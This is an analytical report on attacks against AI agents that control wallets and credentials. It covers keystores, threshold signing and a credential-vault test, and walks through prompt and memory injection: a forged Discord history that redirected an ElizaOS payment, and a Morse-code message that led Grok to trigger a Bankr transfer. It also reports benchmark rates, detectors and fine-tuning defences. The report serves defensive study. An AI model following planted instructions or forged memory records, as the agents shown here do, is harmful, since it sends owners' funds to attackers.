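In one set of trials, the injected text told the agent to read a private key and print it. When the key was in a file that the agent could open, three models together revealed it in 8 of 36 trials (22.2%). With the keystore, they revealed it in none, because there was no key file to read. The trials didn't test whether an attacker could break into the keystore.

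In another set of trials, the agents were told to sign a different document from the one the user had requested. The keystore was in place for every trial, and the researchers switched off all their other checks. The agents had the wrong document signed in 16 of 72 trials (again 22.2%). The keystore had no way to check which document the user wanted.

These percentages don't estimate how often attacks succeed in normal use. The researchers told the models to follow all instructions, and they left a fourth model out of the totals because it followed the injected ones only once in 48 trials. They also ran the attacks against a software emulator, which has none of the physical protection of a real security chip. They confirmed that the system works with a real chip, but a basic signing request took about 350 milliseconds instead of 10.

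Instead of being locked in one device, the key can be split. *Autonomous Agents on Blockchains* (Algithami, 2026) discusses threshold signing, in which several parties each hold a share of the key and produce a signature together without ever assembling the whole key. This aims to remove the single place from which a thief could take it.

Schnorr signatures, which Bitcoin supports, show how this is possible. Let $x$ be the private key, $k$ a random number that the signer uses only once, and $e$ a number calculated from the message and some public values. The secret part of the work is

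$$s = k + e x \pmod q$$

where $q$ is a fixed large prime number. Now suppose that two parties hold shares $x_1$ and $x_2$ that add up to $x$, and that they pick random numbers $k_1$ and $k_2$ that add up to $k$. Each party $i$ calculates $s_i = k_i + e x_i$ on its own. Adding the results gives

$$s_1 + s_2 = (k_1 + k_2) + e(x_1 + x_2) = s \pmod q$$

This is the same signature that the whole key would have produced, and neither party has revealed its share. Real protocols add steps to stop a dishonest party from choosing its random number after learning the other's. Ordinary Ethereum accounts use a different signature, ECDSA, which doesn't break up into a simple sum, so splitting the key takes more complex calculations. Other variants let any two of three parties sign, so losing one share doesn't lock the owner out.

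The owner of a hardware key has to trust the device and whoever runs it, while the owner of a split key has to trust that no attacker will simultaneously compromise enough of the parties holding its shares. If the agent holds one share, an attacker who takes over its sandbox gets that share, which is useless alone. The attacker can still ask the other parties to help sign a transfer, and whether they agree depends on what they check.

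*Secure Autonomous Agent Payments* (2025) describes Shade agents, which operate on the NEAR blockchain and run in several secure enclaves (hardware-protected areas that even the machine's operator can't tamper with). All the enclaves have to approve a transaction, so an attacker who takes over one can't get a transaction through. This would probably protect much less against manipulated context, because enclaves that run the same model on the same false records could all approve the same bad transaction.

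An attacker who can only request signatures from a signing service loses that ability once the owner disconnects the agent, whereas a thief with a copy of the key can keep using it. For a wallet, disconnecting may come too late, because a single signature can transfer everything in it unless the service also enforces spending rules.

### Two experiments on a credential vault

Kenney and colleagues tested Corvic Security Vault, their own employer's product, by running code in a sandbox and looking for the key. The vault keeps each credential in a connector, a record that also names the service the credential is for. Code in the sandbox gets the connector's identifier, and the vault adds the credential to requests for the named host. They ran two experiments on 27 September 2026, one with a connector for FRED, the economic database of the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis, and the other with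 a connector for GitHub.

They set out four properties that the vault should have:

- **Non-observability.** Code in the sandbox can't read the credential in its environment, in the requests it prepares or in the usual credential files.
- **Origin binding.** The vault attaches the credential to requests for the configured host and to no others.
- **No ambient identity.** The sandbox has no cloud account of its own that could stand in for the credential.
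- **Centralised lifecycle.** Administrators manage every connector in one place, and code receives information about a connector without its secret.

The reported results cover only the first three.

As a positive control, the researchers checked that code in the sandbox could make authenticated requests, since a sandbox with no network connection would also leak no keys. The code asked GitHub which account it was using, without supplying a credential. GitHub returned the account's identity, so the vault must have added the token to the request on the way.

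The negative controls were requests to services that should not receive a credential. Three public "echo" services, which send back whatever they receive, returned no credential. OpenAI's interface, for which the sandbox had no connector, replied that authentication was missing, even while the GitHub connector was attached.

The researchers also searched the sandbox. None of its 20 environment variables contained anything that looked like a credential, and none of 12 common credential files existed. Programs on Google's and Amazon's clouds can usually request account credentials from an internal address, but these requests timed out after six seconds. The researchers note that a timeout shows only that the address was unreachable during the test. All 16 probes gave the result the researchers had written down in advance.

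The FRED connector kept its key secret but didn't work. It was configured to send the key in the `Authorization` header, but FRED requires it as a parameter in the web address, so FRED replied that the key was missing. The researchers scored whether a connector worked separately from whether it was secure, so this failure doesn't count against the 16. They conclude that storing keys centrally doesn't ensure that they are configured correctly.

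The failure also makes the FRED experiment slightly weaker evidence of security. FRED never accepted the key, so the experiment doesn't confirm that the vault was attaching one. The clean results from the echo services are stronger evidence in the GitHub experiment, where the key demonstrably worked.

Kenney and colleagues are open about what they left out. They didn't test:

- redirects, in which a permitted host sends the request on to another address
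- DNS rebinding, in which an attacker changes the address behind a permitted name
- theft of an OAuth token while the system renews it
- MCP sessions and browser tools
- a permitted host that an attacker has taken over

The tests included no repeated trials and put the system under no load, and the search for credentials could have missed unfamiliar formats. The tests also didn't cover how the vault encrypts and stores its keys, how it separates customers, or whether its audit logs are complete. An attacker who wanted the key would probably start with something the tests left out.

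Independent evidence is scarce. *Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy* (2026), a November review, still lists credential brokers as an open research direction and notes the lack of benchmarks that measure leaks under realistic development conditions.

### The threats that remain

Kenney and colleagues also rated eight threats before and after adding a vault. They scored the likelihood and impact of each threat from 1 to 5 and multiplied the two, so the worst possible score is 25. These scores are expert judgements about the company's own type of product, and the experiments didn't measure any of them. They are useful only for ranking, so a fall from 20 to 10 wouldn't mean the risk had halved.

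| Threat | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Over-privileged connector | 20 | **15** |
| Indirect prompt injection | 25 | **12** |
| Long-lived token replay | 20 | 8 |
| Leaks through logs or errors | 16 | 8 |
| Connector misconfiguration | 9 | 6 |
| Secret pasted into a prompt | 25 | 4 |
| Sending a credential to the wrong host | 20 | 4 |
| Finding a credential in the sandbox | 20 | 4 |

The three threats at the bottom all require the key to be somewhere it shouldn't be, which the vault is designed to prevent. The experiments give some support to the last two of these ratings.

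An over-privileged connector is one whose credential allows more than the agent's job requires. The vault stores the owner's token without changing its permissions. If an agent only needs to read invoices but its token can also delete them, the vault will authenticate deletions too. The owner has to narrow the token's permissions through the service that issues it. The rating falls from 20 to 15, which the researchers describe as barely a reduction.

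With the vault in place, indirect prompt injection, such as instructions hidden in an invoice, can no longer make the agent reveal the key. This presumably explains most of the drop from 25 to 12. The instructions can still change which request the agent makes, and the vault will add the credential to any request that goes to the right host.

In the table by Kenney and colleagues, the score for misconfiguration fell by only 3 points and the score for prompt injection fell by 13. They write that these two threats moved least, but prompt injection fell more than four of the other seven did. The two stand out because their remaining scores are the highest. Prompt injection's score of 12 is also the least certain, because neither experiment included a prompt injection. The researchers suggest running an established injection benchmark against an agent that uses a vault, which would replace the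 estimate with a measurement.

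## How can an attacker use a key that they cannot read?

An attacker who can write into the agent's context doesn't need to find the key, because the plugin will use it for them. In some of Sambrook and Sovio's keystore trials, agents had the wrong document signed this way, and at least one real wallet owner has lost money through the same weakness.

### Secrecy without control

Let $C$ be the context, $K$ the private key and $a$ the tool call. Leaving random sampling aside, the model is a function of its context, and the plugin signs whatever call comes out:

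$$a = M(C), \qquad s = \mathrm{Sign}_K(a)$$

Credential isolation requires that someone who reads the whole context $C$ learns nothing useful about the key $K$. The context may contain the wallet's public address, which depends on the key, but nobody knows a practical way to recover the key from the address. The model's only input is the context, so its call can't reveal the key either.

Now suppose an attacker adds some text $\delta$ to the context:

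$$a^* = M(C \oplus \delta), \qquad s^* = \mathrm{Sign}_K(a^*)$$

Isolation restricts only what the context contains about $K$. The first equation doesn't involve $K$, so isolation doesn't limit how far $a^*$ can differ from $a$.

This attack doesn't depend on knowing the key, so replacing the key doesn't stop it. If the owner generates a new key and moves the funds to a new wallet, a thief with a copy of the old key can't steal any more. But the attacker's text still leads the model to make the same call, and the plugin signs it with the new key.

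In cryptography, a signing oracle is a system that signs messages of an attacker's choosing. The standard definition of a secure signature scheme lets the attacker use one to get signatures on any messages they like, and requires only that they can't produce a signature for a message they never submitted. A wallet plugin's signature scheme can meet this definition even if the plugin signs an attacker's request to transfer the whole balance.

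Patlan and colleagues also conclude that sandboxing in ElizaOS keeps sensitive data from leaking, but that an attacker can still trick the model into calling a plugin when it shouldn't.

An attacker can only trigger calls that the plugin offers, so a plugin that only reads balances can't be made to send money. The model may also ignore the text that the attacker added, but this depends on the model's judgement, which isolating the key does not improve.

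### Four ways into the context

Patlan and colleagues describe four routes for an attacker's content to enter an agent's context. They tested three of them on ElizaOS agents.

| Attack | Manipulated context | What the attacker needs | Demonstration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct prompt injection | $(p_t \oplus \delta_p,\ d_t,\ k,\ h_t)$ | A conversation with the agent | No separate one |
| Indirect prompt injection | $(p_t,\ d_t \oplus \delta_d,\ k,\ h_t)$ | Material the agent will read | A reply on X |
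| Indirect memory injection | $(p_t,\ d_t,\ k,\ h_{t-1} \oplus c^*_{t-1})$ | One earlier message that the agent saves | A message on Discord that redirected a payment on X |
| Direct memory injection | $(p_t,\ d_t,\ k,\ h_t \oplus \delta_h)$ | Write access to the memory database | A false record that redirected a payment on a Cosmos test network |

In indirect memory injection, the manipulated context from one step becomes part of the history for the next.

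A prompt injection usually has to make the agent act immediately, despite whatever defences are active. According to Patlan and colleagues, a good memory injection draws little or no reaction when the attacker plants it and takes effect only when the agent retrieves it. They compare it to a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that an attacker trains into a model, except that the attacker plants a memory injection while the agent is running.

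The first two rows are hard to tell apart in practice. The researchers count a stranger's reply on X as external data, but an owner can also give the agent orders by posting on X, so both kinds of post arrive through the same channel.

### What ElizaOS keeps from the model

Patlan and colleagues praise how ElizaOS handles secrets and report that the sandboxing worked in their experiments. They also write that each plugin handles only its own credentials. The Discord plugin, for example, handles only the Discord login.

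The sample code in ElizaOS's *Secrets Management* fetches a wallet key from the agent's settings without identifying the plugin requesting it, so the separation between plugins appears to be a convention rather than an enforced boundary.

According to ElizaOS's *Overview* of the Ethereum plugin, the plugin can also derive its wallet inside a secure enclave. This makes the key harder to steal, but the model still chooses the recipient.

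### A stranger's request on X

The researchers began with what they call a strawman attack. They connected an ElizaOS agent to an X account and to a wallet on Sepolia, a test version of Ethereum whose currency has no value. The agent's task was to post and to answer replies. In one reply, the attacker asked it to send 0.001 ETH to "my other account", and the agent did so.

They then repeated the attack on the main Ethereum network, where the agent transferred real funds. The request was undisguised and used no technical trick. The agent had a funded wallet and tended to help people on X, and the system had no record of who was allowed to spend the money.

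Patlan and colleagues initially stopped this attack by changing the prompt. They put text from X between tags, instructed the model to treat everything inside the tags as data, and added a warning about requests to transfer funds. This defence worked until the wallet's owner made a legitimate transfer through another channel. After that, no prompt-based defence on X blocked a malicious request.

ElizaOS had saved the owner's transfer in its history and loaded it into the context on X. According to the researchers, the new payment no longer looked suspicious to the model because the context showed that a similar one had already gone through. That history was true, but if a real payment can weaken the defence, an attacker has good reason to insert a false record of one.

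### A false record from Discord

On 4 March 2025, the researchers sent the agent a long message on Discord that imitated the format of its own conversation history, including the timestamps and short user codes. The message contained, in order:

1. an ordinary thank-you
2. a supposed order from a system administrator to send every transfer to one address, whatever address the user named
3. a worked example of such a transfer, including the structured output that the wallet plugin expects, with the attacker's address already filled in
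4. a forged reply in which the agent agreed
5. a forged transfer for another user, which followed the new rule
6. a harmless question about flowers

The agent answered the question about flowers, and its reply would have looked normal to anyone watching the channel. But ElizaOS saved the whole message, and all its plugins use the same memory.

About a minute later, a user on X asked the agent to send 0.001 ETH on Sepolia to a different address. The agent sent the payment to the address in the planted record instead.

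When the plugin called the model again for the details of the transfer, the model took them from the false record, which was among the recent messages. The attacker's address was well-formed, so it passed the plugin's check, and the plugin produced a valid signature with the owner's key. On the blockchain, the theft is indistinguishable from a payment that the owner wanted.

The agent named the attacker's address in its reply on X and insisted that this was the right account, as the planted text had told it to. It posted the reply about 26 seconds before it confirmed the transfer, but the process included no pause for the user to object.

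The sums were tiny, and the Discord attack moved only test currency. The researchers also ran the agent themselves, so the test doesn't show how often a stranger could do this to somebody else's agent. The short gap between planting the record and requesting the transfer matters too. ElizaOS keeps its history through restarts, but Patlan and colleagues describe it as reloading recent history. On a busy server, later messages might push a planted record out of the context before anybody asked for a transfer, though an attacker could plant it again.

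The test shows that one user's message on one platform can redirect another user's payment on a second platform without exposing the key. In the benchmark the researchers built afterwards, memory injection succeeded more often than prompt injection against every model they compared.

### Why the agent believed the record

A person reading the Discord channel could see that one user had typed the whole message, including the supposed administrator's order. But after ElizaOS saved the message and put it back into the context, the model received only lines of text in the usual format. Patlan and colleagues point out that neither ElizaOS nor the model verifies where a memory came from.

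Other memory systems lose the same information without any forgery. Many agents condense old conversations into notes instead of keeping full transcripts. *Endogenous Authorization Laundering* (Vaughan, 2026) summarises two studies of what happens to permissions when they do this. One tested seven such systems with seven language models, and in 48 of the 49 combinations the notes kept a claim but dropped the limits on who could rely on it. The other found that in up to about half of unauthorised requests, the memory recorded a permission that nobody had the right to give. Agents then acted on the false permission in 98.6% of matched trials.

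An attacker may therefore not need to impersonate an administrator. If someone without authority asks for something and the agent records it in its notes as settled policy, the agent can't distinguish it from real policy in the next session.

*Hacking ChatGPT by Planting False Memories into Its Data* (Schneier, 2024) describes an earlier attack in which a researcher planted false memories in ChatGPT to make its Mac application copy all of a user's conversations to his server. The victim had to ask ChatGPT to view a link that led to a malicious image. In ElizaOS, everyone who talks to the agent shares its memory, so the victim on X didn't have to open anything.

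An attacker with access to the database that stores an agent's memory can redirect payments without sending the agent a message. In the earlier version of their paper, Patlan and colleagues inserted one record into the memory of an agent that handles transfers on the Cosmos network. The record contained an instruction to replace the recipient in all future transfers. When a user requested a payment on the test network, the money went to the attacker, with no prompt injection at the time of the request. This attack requires much more access than sending a Discord message does, but many ElizaOS agents store their memory with outside hosting services.

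### Fifty times leverage

An attacker can change the terms of a trade rather than its recipient. In an example from Patlan and colleagues, an attacker called Melissa uses Discord to plant a fake order from an administrator to make all copied trades at 50x leverage. Later, on X, a user called Bob asks the agent to copy another trader's most recent trade. The agent replies that it is copying the trade, and the call it sends specifies the account to copy, Bob's own account and a leverage of 50.

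Leverage means trading with borrowed money. At 50x, Bob controls a position worth fifty times what he put in, so a 2% price move against him wipes out his stake ($50 \times 2\% = 100\%$).

This trade is an illustration of the attack, not one the paper reports. It would be harder to catch than the redirected payment. The call doesn't contain Melissa's address, so a list of approved recipients wouldn't help. Bob never mentioned leverage, so the value Melissa filled in doesn't contradict anything he wrote. She may not profit directly unless she has bet against the position, but a malicious user who wants to hurt a competitor's customers wouldn't need to profit.

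### The developers' reply

Shaw Walters, who created ElizaOS, responded to the research in Ars Technica. According to Tech Brew's *AI agents may be vulnerable to financial attacks* (2025), he said that administrators can require validation and authentication before an agent makes a payment. Patlan answered that role-based defences don't stop the attack, because the planted record changes the destination of the next transfer that anybody requests. When the administrator requests a payment, the administrator's money goes to the attacker.

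Patlan is right about any check on *who* is asking, because the victim in this attack is a legitimate user making a legitimate request and would pass. Validation could also mean comparing the final recipient with the one the user named, which would have caught the redirected payment. The plugin that the researchers attacked did not compare them.

ElizaOS has since changed, but mostly to address other problems. In December 2025, ElizaOS (2025) reported fixing a bug that had put environment variables into unencrypted settings and exposed private keys and API keys through public endpoints. This fix helps keep keys secret, but it would not have affected the attack from Discord. ElizaOS's undated page *Security architecture* lists ten protections for the server and its secrets, including one that stops outsiders from overwriting the wallet key, but none deals with prompt injection or memory injection.

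In April 2026, ElizaOS (2026) announced two settings that come closer. One lets an operator turn off memory creation, and the other restricts which sources the agent remembers. ElizaOS recommends them for privacy, compliance and debugging, and its announcement doesn't mention attacks. Restricting memory to trusted sources would probably have blocked the Discord message. But the agent would also stop remembering what its other users said, and shared memory is one of the reasons people use ElizaOS.

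The second is a signing service. ElizaOS's *Wallet & Crypto* describes it for a newer built-in wallet, not for the plugin in the experiments. Sandboxed agent code submits an unsigned transaction, and the service checks it against a policy before signing. By default, the policy allows up to 0.1 ETH per transaction, 10 transactions an hour and 50 a day, and requires a person to approve any transaction above 0.01 ETH. The list of permitted addresses is empty by default, which permits every address.

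The redirected 0.001 ETH would pass all of these defaults. An attacker who stayed at the approval threshold could take 0.5 ETH a day ($50 \times 0.01$) without a person seeing any of it.

The risk may be greater for other tokens, because the caps apply only to a transaction's value in the network's own currency. When a wallet sends an ordinary Ethereum token, that value is normally zero, and the transaction's data field holds the real recipient and amount. As documented, the default policy would therefore allow a transfer of any number of tokens, unless the owner restricts which contracts or functions the wallet may use.

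### Grok's wallet

On 4 May 2026, an attacker who never obtained a private key took about $170,000 worth of tokens from a wallet linked to Grok, the chatbot that xAI runs on X. CryptoSlate's *Grok's crypto wallet was just exploited by a tweet* reconstructs the theft from public posts and the blockchain record.

The wallet came from Bankr, a service that carries out cryptocurrency transactions requested in ordinary language, including in public posts that tag its bot. Bankr automatically creates a wallet for every X account that interacts with it, and whoever controls the X account controls the wallet. Grok's account had interacted with Bankr, so it had a wallet. Bankr's founder, known as 0xDeployer, said that nobody at xAI administered the wallet, according to BeInCrypto's *How AI Was Tricked Into Stealing $150,000 From Grok Wallet*.

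This arrangement treats a post from an account as an order from its owner. That is roughly true for a person's account, but Grok's account posts text that a language model writes in response to strangers.

The theft had four steps:

1. The wallet held a Bankr Club Membership token, which widened its power to make transfers. BeInCrypto reports that the attacker sent the token as a gift. CryptoSlate reports only that the attacker found it there beforehand.
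2. The attacker posted a message to Grok in Morse code, with some extra formatting to obscure it. The attacker later deleted the post, so its exact wording is unknown.
3. Grok decoded the message and replied in plain English. The reply tagged Bankr's bot and asked it to send the tokens.
4. Bankr's bot took the reply as a payment order and sent 3 billion DRB tokens to the attacker's address on the Base network.

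If the account of the gift is correct, the first step by itself reveals a serious design fault. Anyone can send a token to a blockchain address without the recipient's approval, so an attacker could have raised the wallet's permissions from outside without manipulating a model.

The rest is the formal argument with two models in a row. Write $M_G$ and $C_G$ for Grok and its context, and $M_B$ and $C_B$ for Bankr's agent and its context. The call that Bankr signed was

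$$a^* = M_B\big(C_B \oplus M_G(C_G \oplus \delta)\big)$$

The attacker wrote only $\delta$. They had to go through Grok because Bankr's agent would spend from Grok's wallet only on instructions from Grok's account. Grok decoded a puzzle, as people often ask chatbots to do. It needed no access to the wallet, and its reply became dangerous only because another program treated it as an instruction. Both Grok and Bankr's agent fit Hardy's description of a confused deputy, since the attacker used the authority of Grok's account through Grok and the key through Bankr's agent.

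An earlier version of Bankr's agent had a fixed rule to ignore replies from Grok, to prevent one model from injecting instructions into another. 0xDeployer said the developers left this rule out when they rewrote the agent. The new version still protected the key but no longer had this limit on its use, and nothing visibly failed until somebody exploited the gap.

Estimates of the loss vary slightly with the token's price. BeInCrypto puts it near $174,000 at the time of the transfer, and OECD's *AI Prompt Injection Exploit Drains Grok-Linked Crypto Wallet* (2026) gives a range of $150,000 to $200,000. The attacker returned about 80% of the funds. According to CryptoSlate, 0xDeployer planned to discuss the remaining 20% with the DRB community, while other reports described part of it as an informal bug bounty. Nobody could reverse the transfer, so the recovery depended on the attacker's cooperation.

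Bankr then put a stronger block on Grok's account. It also pointed owners to controls they already had, such as API keys with narrower permissions and a switch that stops Bankr from acting on replies on X. The switch would have prevented this theft, but an owner has to turn it on, and Grok's wallet had no administrator.

### The fourteen wallets

Bankr suffered a second breach two weeks later. On 19 May it announced that an attacker had gained access to 14 of its wallets. BeInCrypto's *Bankr Joins May Hack Wave With 14-Wallets Breached* reports that the company paused transactions and promised to reimburse users in full.

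The cause is disputed. Yu Xian, founder of the blockchain security firm SlowMist, thought the attacker had probably exploited the trust between Grok and Bankr's bot again, partly through prompt injection, according to MetaTrader's *Crypto AI Platform Bankr Locks Down System* (2026). But AMBCrypto's *Bankr attack raises alarm after hackers access 14 crypto wallets* (2026) reports that Bankr told victims to stop using the affected wallets at once, because the attacker might already have the private key or the seed phrase, a list of words from which anyone can regenerate a wallet's keys.

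The remedy depends on which explanation is correct. If the attacker only manipulated the agent, Bankr could block the route the attacker used and the wallets would be safe to use again, but if the attacker copied the keys, the wallets are permanently compromised and better handling of the context wouldn't have helped.

Xian's explanation has a problem. On 4 May, a reply from Grok could trigger spending from Grok's wallet because Bankr ties each wallet to one X account. The same trick wouldn't obviously give access to 14 other people's wallets, and Bankr had blocked Grok's account by then, so the attacker would have needed some further step. But the warning that keys might have leaked isn't strong evidence of a leak, since a careful company would issue one whether or not keys had leaked.

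The loss figures don't agree either.

| Source | Figure | What it refers to |
|---|---|---|
| AMBCrypto | $150,000 | Total losses that Bankr promised to repay |
| MEXC | Up to $150,000 | Losses per wallet |
| Yu Xian, in MetaTrader | $440,000 | Holdings of three addresses linked to the attacker |

The first two figures probably come from the same statement, which one of the outlets misread. Xian's figure measures something different, because the three addresses may have held money from other sources and the attacker may have moved some of the stolen funds elsewhere.

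The theft of 4 May is therefore better evidence than the breach of 19 May that an attacker can spend with a key they never see. The later breach may be a second example, or it may be an ordinary theft of keys.

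## How often do models act on manipulated context, and can training or screening stop it?

The theft from Grok's wallet proves that these attacks can succeed, but a single case isn't enough to estimate how often they do. Researchers estimate this by running many attacks against an agent in a test environment. They report the attack success rate, the share of attacks in which the agent does, or tries to do, what the attacker wanted. For a single prompt injection against one of the best models of 2026, the rate can be close to zero. It is far higher for many cheap models and for attackers who can keep trying. In tests on older models, it was also far higher when the attacker's text came from the agent's memory.

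### CrAIBench

After attacking ElizaOS, Patlan and colleagues built CrAIBench, a benchmark of 166 cryptocurrency tasks and 685 injections. It extends AgentDojo, the public benchmark that Sambrook and Sovio took their injection from. To keep the tasks realistic, Patlan's team surveyed the plugins that ElizaOS agents use and picked actions such as transferring tokens, placing trades and voting.

| Domain | Tasks | Injections | Style of attack | Example of the attacker's goal |
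|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain (transfers, staking) | 32 | 64 | Blunt, written for one task | Turn a withdrawal into a deposit |
| Trading | 94 | 470 | Persuasive, reusable across tasks | Swap ETH for a token called PHISH, citing a "security policy" |
| DAO/NFT | 40 | 151 | The most manipulative | Always vote for one proposal and skip confirmation |

(Staking means locking up coins to earn a return. A DAO is an organisation whose members vote through a blockchain, and an NFT is a unique digital token.)

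Most of the tasks take several steps, such as reading a file, checking a price and placing an order. After each run, software checks the simulated accounts to see whether the attacker's goal was met.

The researchers tested whether the same core text works better as a memory than as a prompt injection. For the prompt injections, they switched off the agent's memory and put the text into material the agent read during the task. They wrapped it in the message format that had worked best in AgentDojo, which addresses the model by name, carries the user's signature and labels the message as important. For the memory injections, they kept the text out of the task material and put it in a block introduced as a summary of past plans and actions, without personal details or urgent language.

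Memory injection succeeded more often than prompt injection on all four models: GPT-4o mini, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The more capable models resisted both attacks better, but the improvement was very uneven. Claude 3.7 Sonnet acted on almost none of the prompt injections but on 55.1% of the memory injections.

These models date from 2024 and early 2025, so the percentages are out of date. The gap between the two attacks is more interesting, although the attacks differ in both channel and wrapping. AgentDojo's wrapper had been public since 2024, and developers may have trained their models to recognise messages like it. If so, part of the gap comes from the familiar wrapper and not from a greater tendency to act on injected memory.

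CrAIBench also starts with the false memory already in place. A real attack has to get through three stages:

$$P(\text{success}) = P(\text{saved}) \times P(\text{retrieved} \mid \text{saved}) \times P(\text{acted on} \mid \text{retrieved})$$

The benchmark measures only the last factor. If, for illustration, one planted message in four were saved and later retrieved for the right request, the 55.1% would fall to about 14% ($0.25 \times 0.551$). ElizaOS saves whole conversations, so the chances that a recent message is saved and retrieved are probably both close to 1. An agent that stores only a few selected facts would be harder to poison.

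### Warnings in the prompt

The easiest defence is to tell the model to be careful. Patlan and colleagues compared three system prompts, the standing instructions that a developer gives a model. The first had no explicit warning, the second told the model not to carry out harmful instructions from memory or tools, and the third told it to get the user's confirmation before any financial transaction. All three also had markers around retrieved content and a note that it was data.

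The stronger prompts stopped many prompt injections. They did much less against memory injection, especially in the DAO/NFT tasks, where agents often went ahead even when the prompt required confirmation. Both the confirmation rule and a false memory saying that the user had waived it were just text in the model's context, so the model had to choose which to follow.

Warnings can also make an agent less useful. In a separate test on Qwen-2.5-14B-Instruct, a small open model, a security prompt cut the success rate of memory injection from 85.1% to 55.4%. But it also cut the share of attacked tasks that the agent completed as the user wanted, without side effects, from 44.6% to 19.0%.

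Mithil Roshan and Shashank Nagesh found a similar pattern in a 2026 study of a coding agent, according to IT-Online's *When AI goes rogue, the right words matter* (2026). Stronger security prompts reduced the success rate of single-message attacks from 19.48% to 2.60%, but the rate for attacks spread over several exchanges fell only from 75% to 46.88%. These percentages are consistent with samples as small as 77 and 32 attacks, so the exact values are uncertain, but the difference between the two kinds of attack is large. Public agents are exposed to the longer kind because strangers can send them more than one message.

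### Detectors

Patlan and colleagues also put three detectors (models that screen text for injections) in front of GPT-4o and tried memory injections from all three domains. They set Meta's PromptGuard 2 and a classifier from the company ProtectAI to wrongly flag fewer than 10% of harmless inputs. The third, DataSentinel, had no such setting and wrongly flagged 40% of the ordinary user tasks, so they let all of those tasks through regardless.

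PromptGuard 2 did best of the detectors tested but still missed about half of the malicious memories. ProtectAI's classifier missed more, and DataSentinel was barely better than no detector.

The researchers' explanation is that these detectors look for text that gives orders. A memory injection reads like a record of orders the agent accepted earlier, and it can end with a harmless question, like the one about flowers on Discord. This seems plausible and suggests that a detector trained on false memories would do better. But false alarms would remain a problem. At a rate of 10%, an agent that receives 1,000 harmless messages a day would block 100 of them.

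The case for screening is stronger when it covers everything that enters the context. In Claude Code and Claude Cowork, tool calls pass through proxies that can inspect a result before the model receives it, and Anthropic notes that a small, fast model can do the inspection. The company accepts the extra delay because checking afterwards is of little use. Once a poisoned result has led the agent to send data out, the log contains only a successful, permitted call.

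### Training the model to resist

Patlan and colleagues got their best result from fine-tuning, or training an existing model further on chosen examples. They took 2,199 blockchain requests from a public dataset, added memory injections to them, and mixed in 3,000 harmless tasks. For each example, GPT-4o wrote a short chain of reasoning that led to the right call. They trained the 14-billion-parameter Qwen model on this data and tested it on 121 memory injections across 31 single-step tasks.

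| Qwen-2.5-14B-Instruct | Attacks that succeeded | Tasks done properly under attack | Tasks done properly without attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 85.1% | 44.6% | 83.9% |
| With a security prompt | 55.4% | 19.0% | 83.9% |
| After fine-tuning | **1.7%** | **85.1%** | **87.1%** |

Unlike the security prompt, the training didn't make the agent less useful. When the training examples left out the reasoning, 8.3% of attacks still succeeded. Training on attacks alone, without harmless tasks, lowered ordinary performance to about 80%.

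The 1.7% is two successful attacks out of 121, so the true rate for attacks of this type could be as high as about 6%. A bigger concern is that the attacks were fixed in advance. The researchers trained a model against memory injections and then tested it on memory injections from their own benchmark, but no attacker studied the new model and rewrote the text until something worked. Qwen's weights are public, so an attacker whose target runs a published version could search for working text offline without the owner noticing. The tasks were also short, while attacks in the larger benchmark had several steps in which to mislead the agent. I would expect a higher rate with attackers who adapt and longer tasks, but this test doesn't show how much higher.

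Google DeepMind (2025) fine-tuned its Gemini models on attacks from an automated system that kept producing new injections. It reports a much lower attack success rate, with no significant loss of performance on normal tasks. This kind of training can be updated as attackers change their methods, but it can't cover every text that someone might write.

Memory also sets a limit that better training can't remove. Suppose the owner once told the agent to send all rent payments to a new address, and the agent saved the instruction. An attacker plants a record in exactly the same form, with a different address. If $C'$ is the context that a genuine instruction to use the attacker's address would have produced, and the forgery is perfect, then

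$$C \oplus \delta = C' \quad\Rightarrow\quad M(C \oplus \delta) = M(C')$$

If a forged memory record has the same text as a genuine one, the model receives the same input in both cases and must respond in the same way. It can refuse all standing instructions about recipients, which makes memory less useful, or follow them and be open to a good forgery. A detector that reads only the text has the same problem. To tell genuine records from forged ones, the system needs reliable information about who wrote them.

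### Cheap models and flagships

Mellafe Zuvic compared 27 models in a study published in June 2026. The attacks were task-aligned, meaning the injected text presented a forbidden action as a necessary step in the user's task. On average, the 12 cheaper models attempted the action in 60.3% of trials, and the 15 flagship models in 18.9%.

These are attempts inside a sandbox, where the test software blocked any real damage. In a deployed agent, an attempt causes a loss only if no later safeguard stops it. The source gives no confidence interval for the gap between the groups, and the averages hide wide differences between models. GPT-4o mini and GLM-4.5-Air attempted the action every time. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite did so in 98% of trials, while the preview of the larger Gemini 3.1 Pro never did. A developer who switches from Pro to Flash-Lite to save money could lose nearly all of the model's resistance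 without changing anything else in the agent.

The wording of an attack can matter as much as the model. Mellafe Zuvic ran some models on a crude version of each injection as well:

| Model | Crude injection | Task-aligned injection |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.7 | 28.3% | 100% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0% | 57.1% |
| Mistral Large | 2.7% | 45.9% |

Tests that used only crude injections would have made Gemma look safe. But task-aligned injections weren't always more effective. Latam-GPT, a model for Latin America, attempted the action more often under the task-aligned version in English (52% against 32%) but less often in Spanish (4% against 24%). Mellafe Zuvic cautions that the Spanish result may come from the model's difficulty producing tool calls in the test's format.

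### The arithmetic of repeated tries

An attacker who fails can usually send another message. If each try succeeds with probability $p$ and the tries are independent, the chance of at least one success in $k$ tries is

$$P(k) = 1 - (1-p)^k$$

Anthropic reports that attacks on Claude Opus 4.7 in Gray Swan's Agent Red Teaming benchmark succeeded about 0.1% of the time on a single try, and 5–6% of the time when the attacker had 100 tries and could adapt. If the tries were independent, a 0.1% success rate would give $1 - 0.999^{100} \approx 9.5\%$ over 100 tries. But the 0.1% figure is rounded, and a rate of 0.06% would give 5.8%, so the two reported figures are reasonably consistent.

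For Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, the formula fails badly. VentureBeat reports that when the model operated a graphical interface, a single attack succeeded 17.8% of the time. At that rate, 200 independent tries would succeed almost with certainty, but the measured figure was 78.6%. The tries aren't independent, because some scenarios are much harder to attack than others. If scenario $i$ has its own success rate $p_i$, the average over $n$ scenarios is

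$$P(k) = 1 - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(1-p_i)^k$$

In scenarios with $p_i$ near zero, the attacker keeps failing however long they continue, and in the others they soon succeed. Owners need to know which kind of scenario their agent resembles, which an average rate doesn't show.

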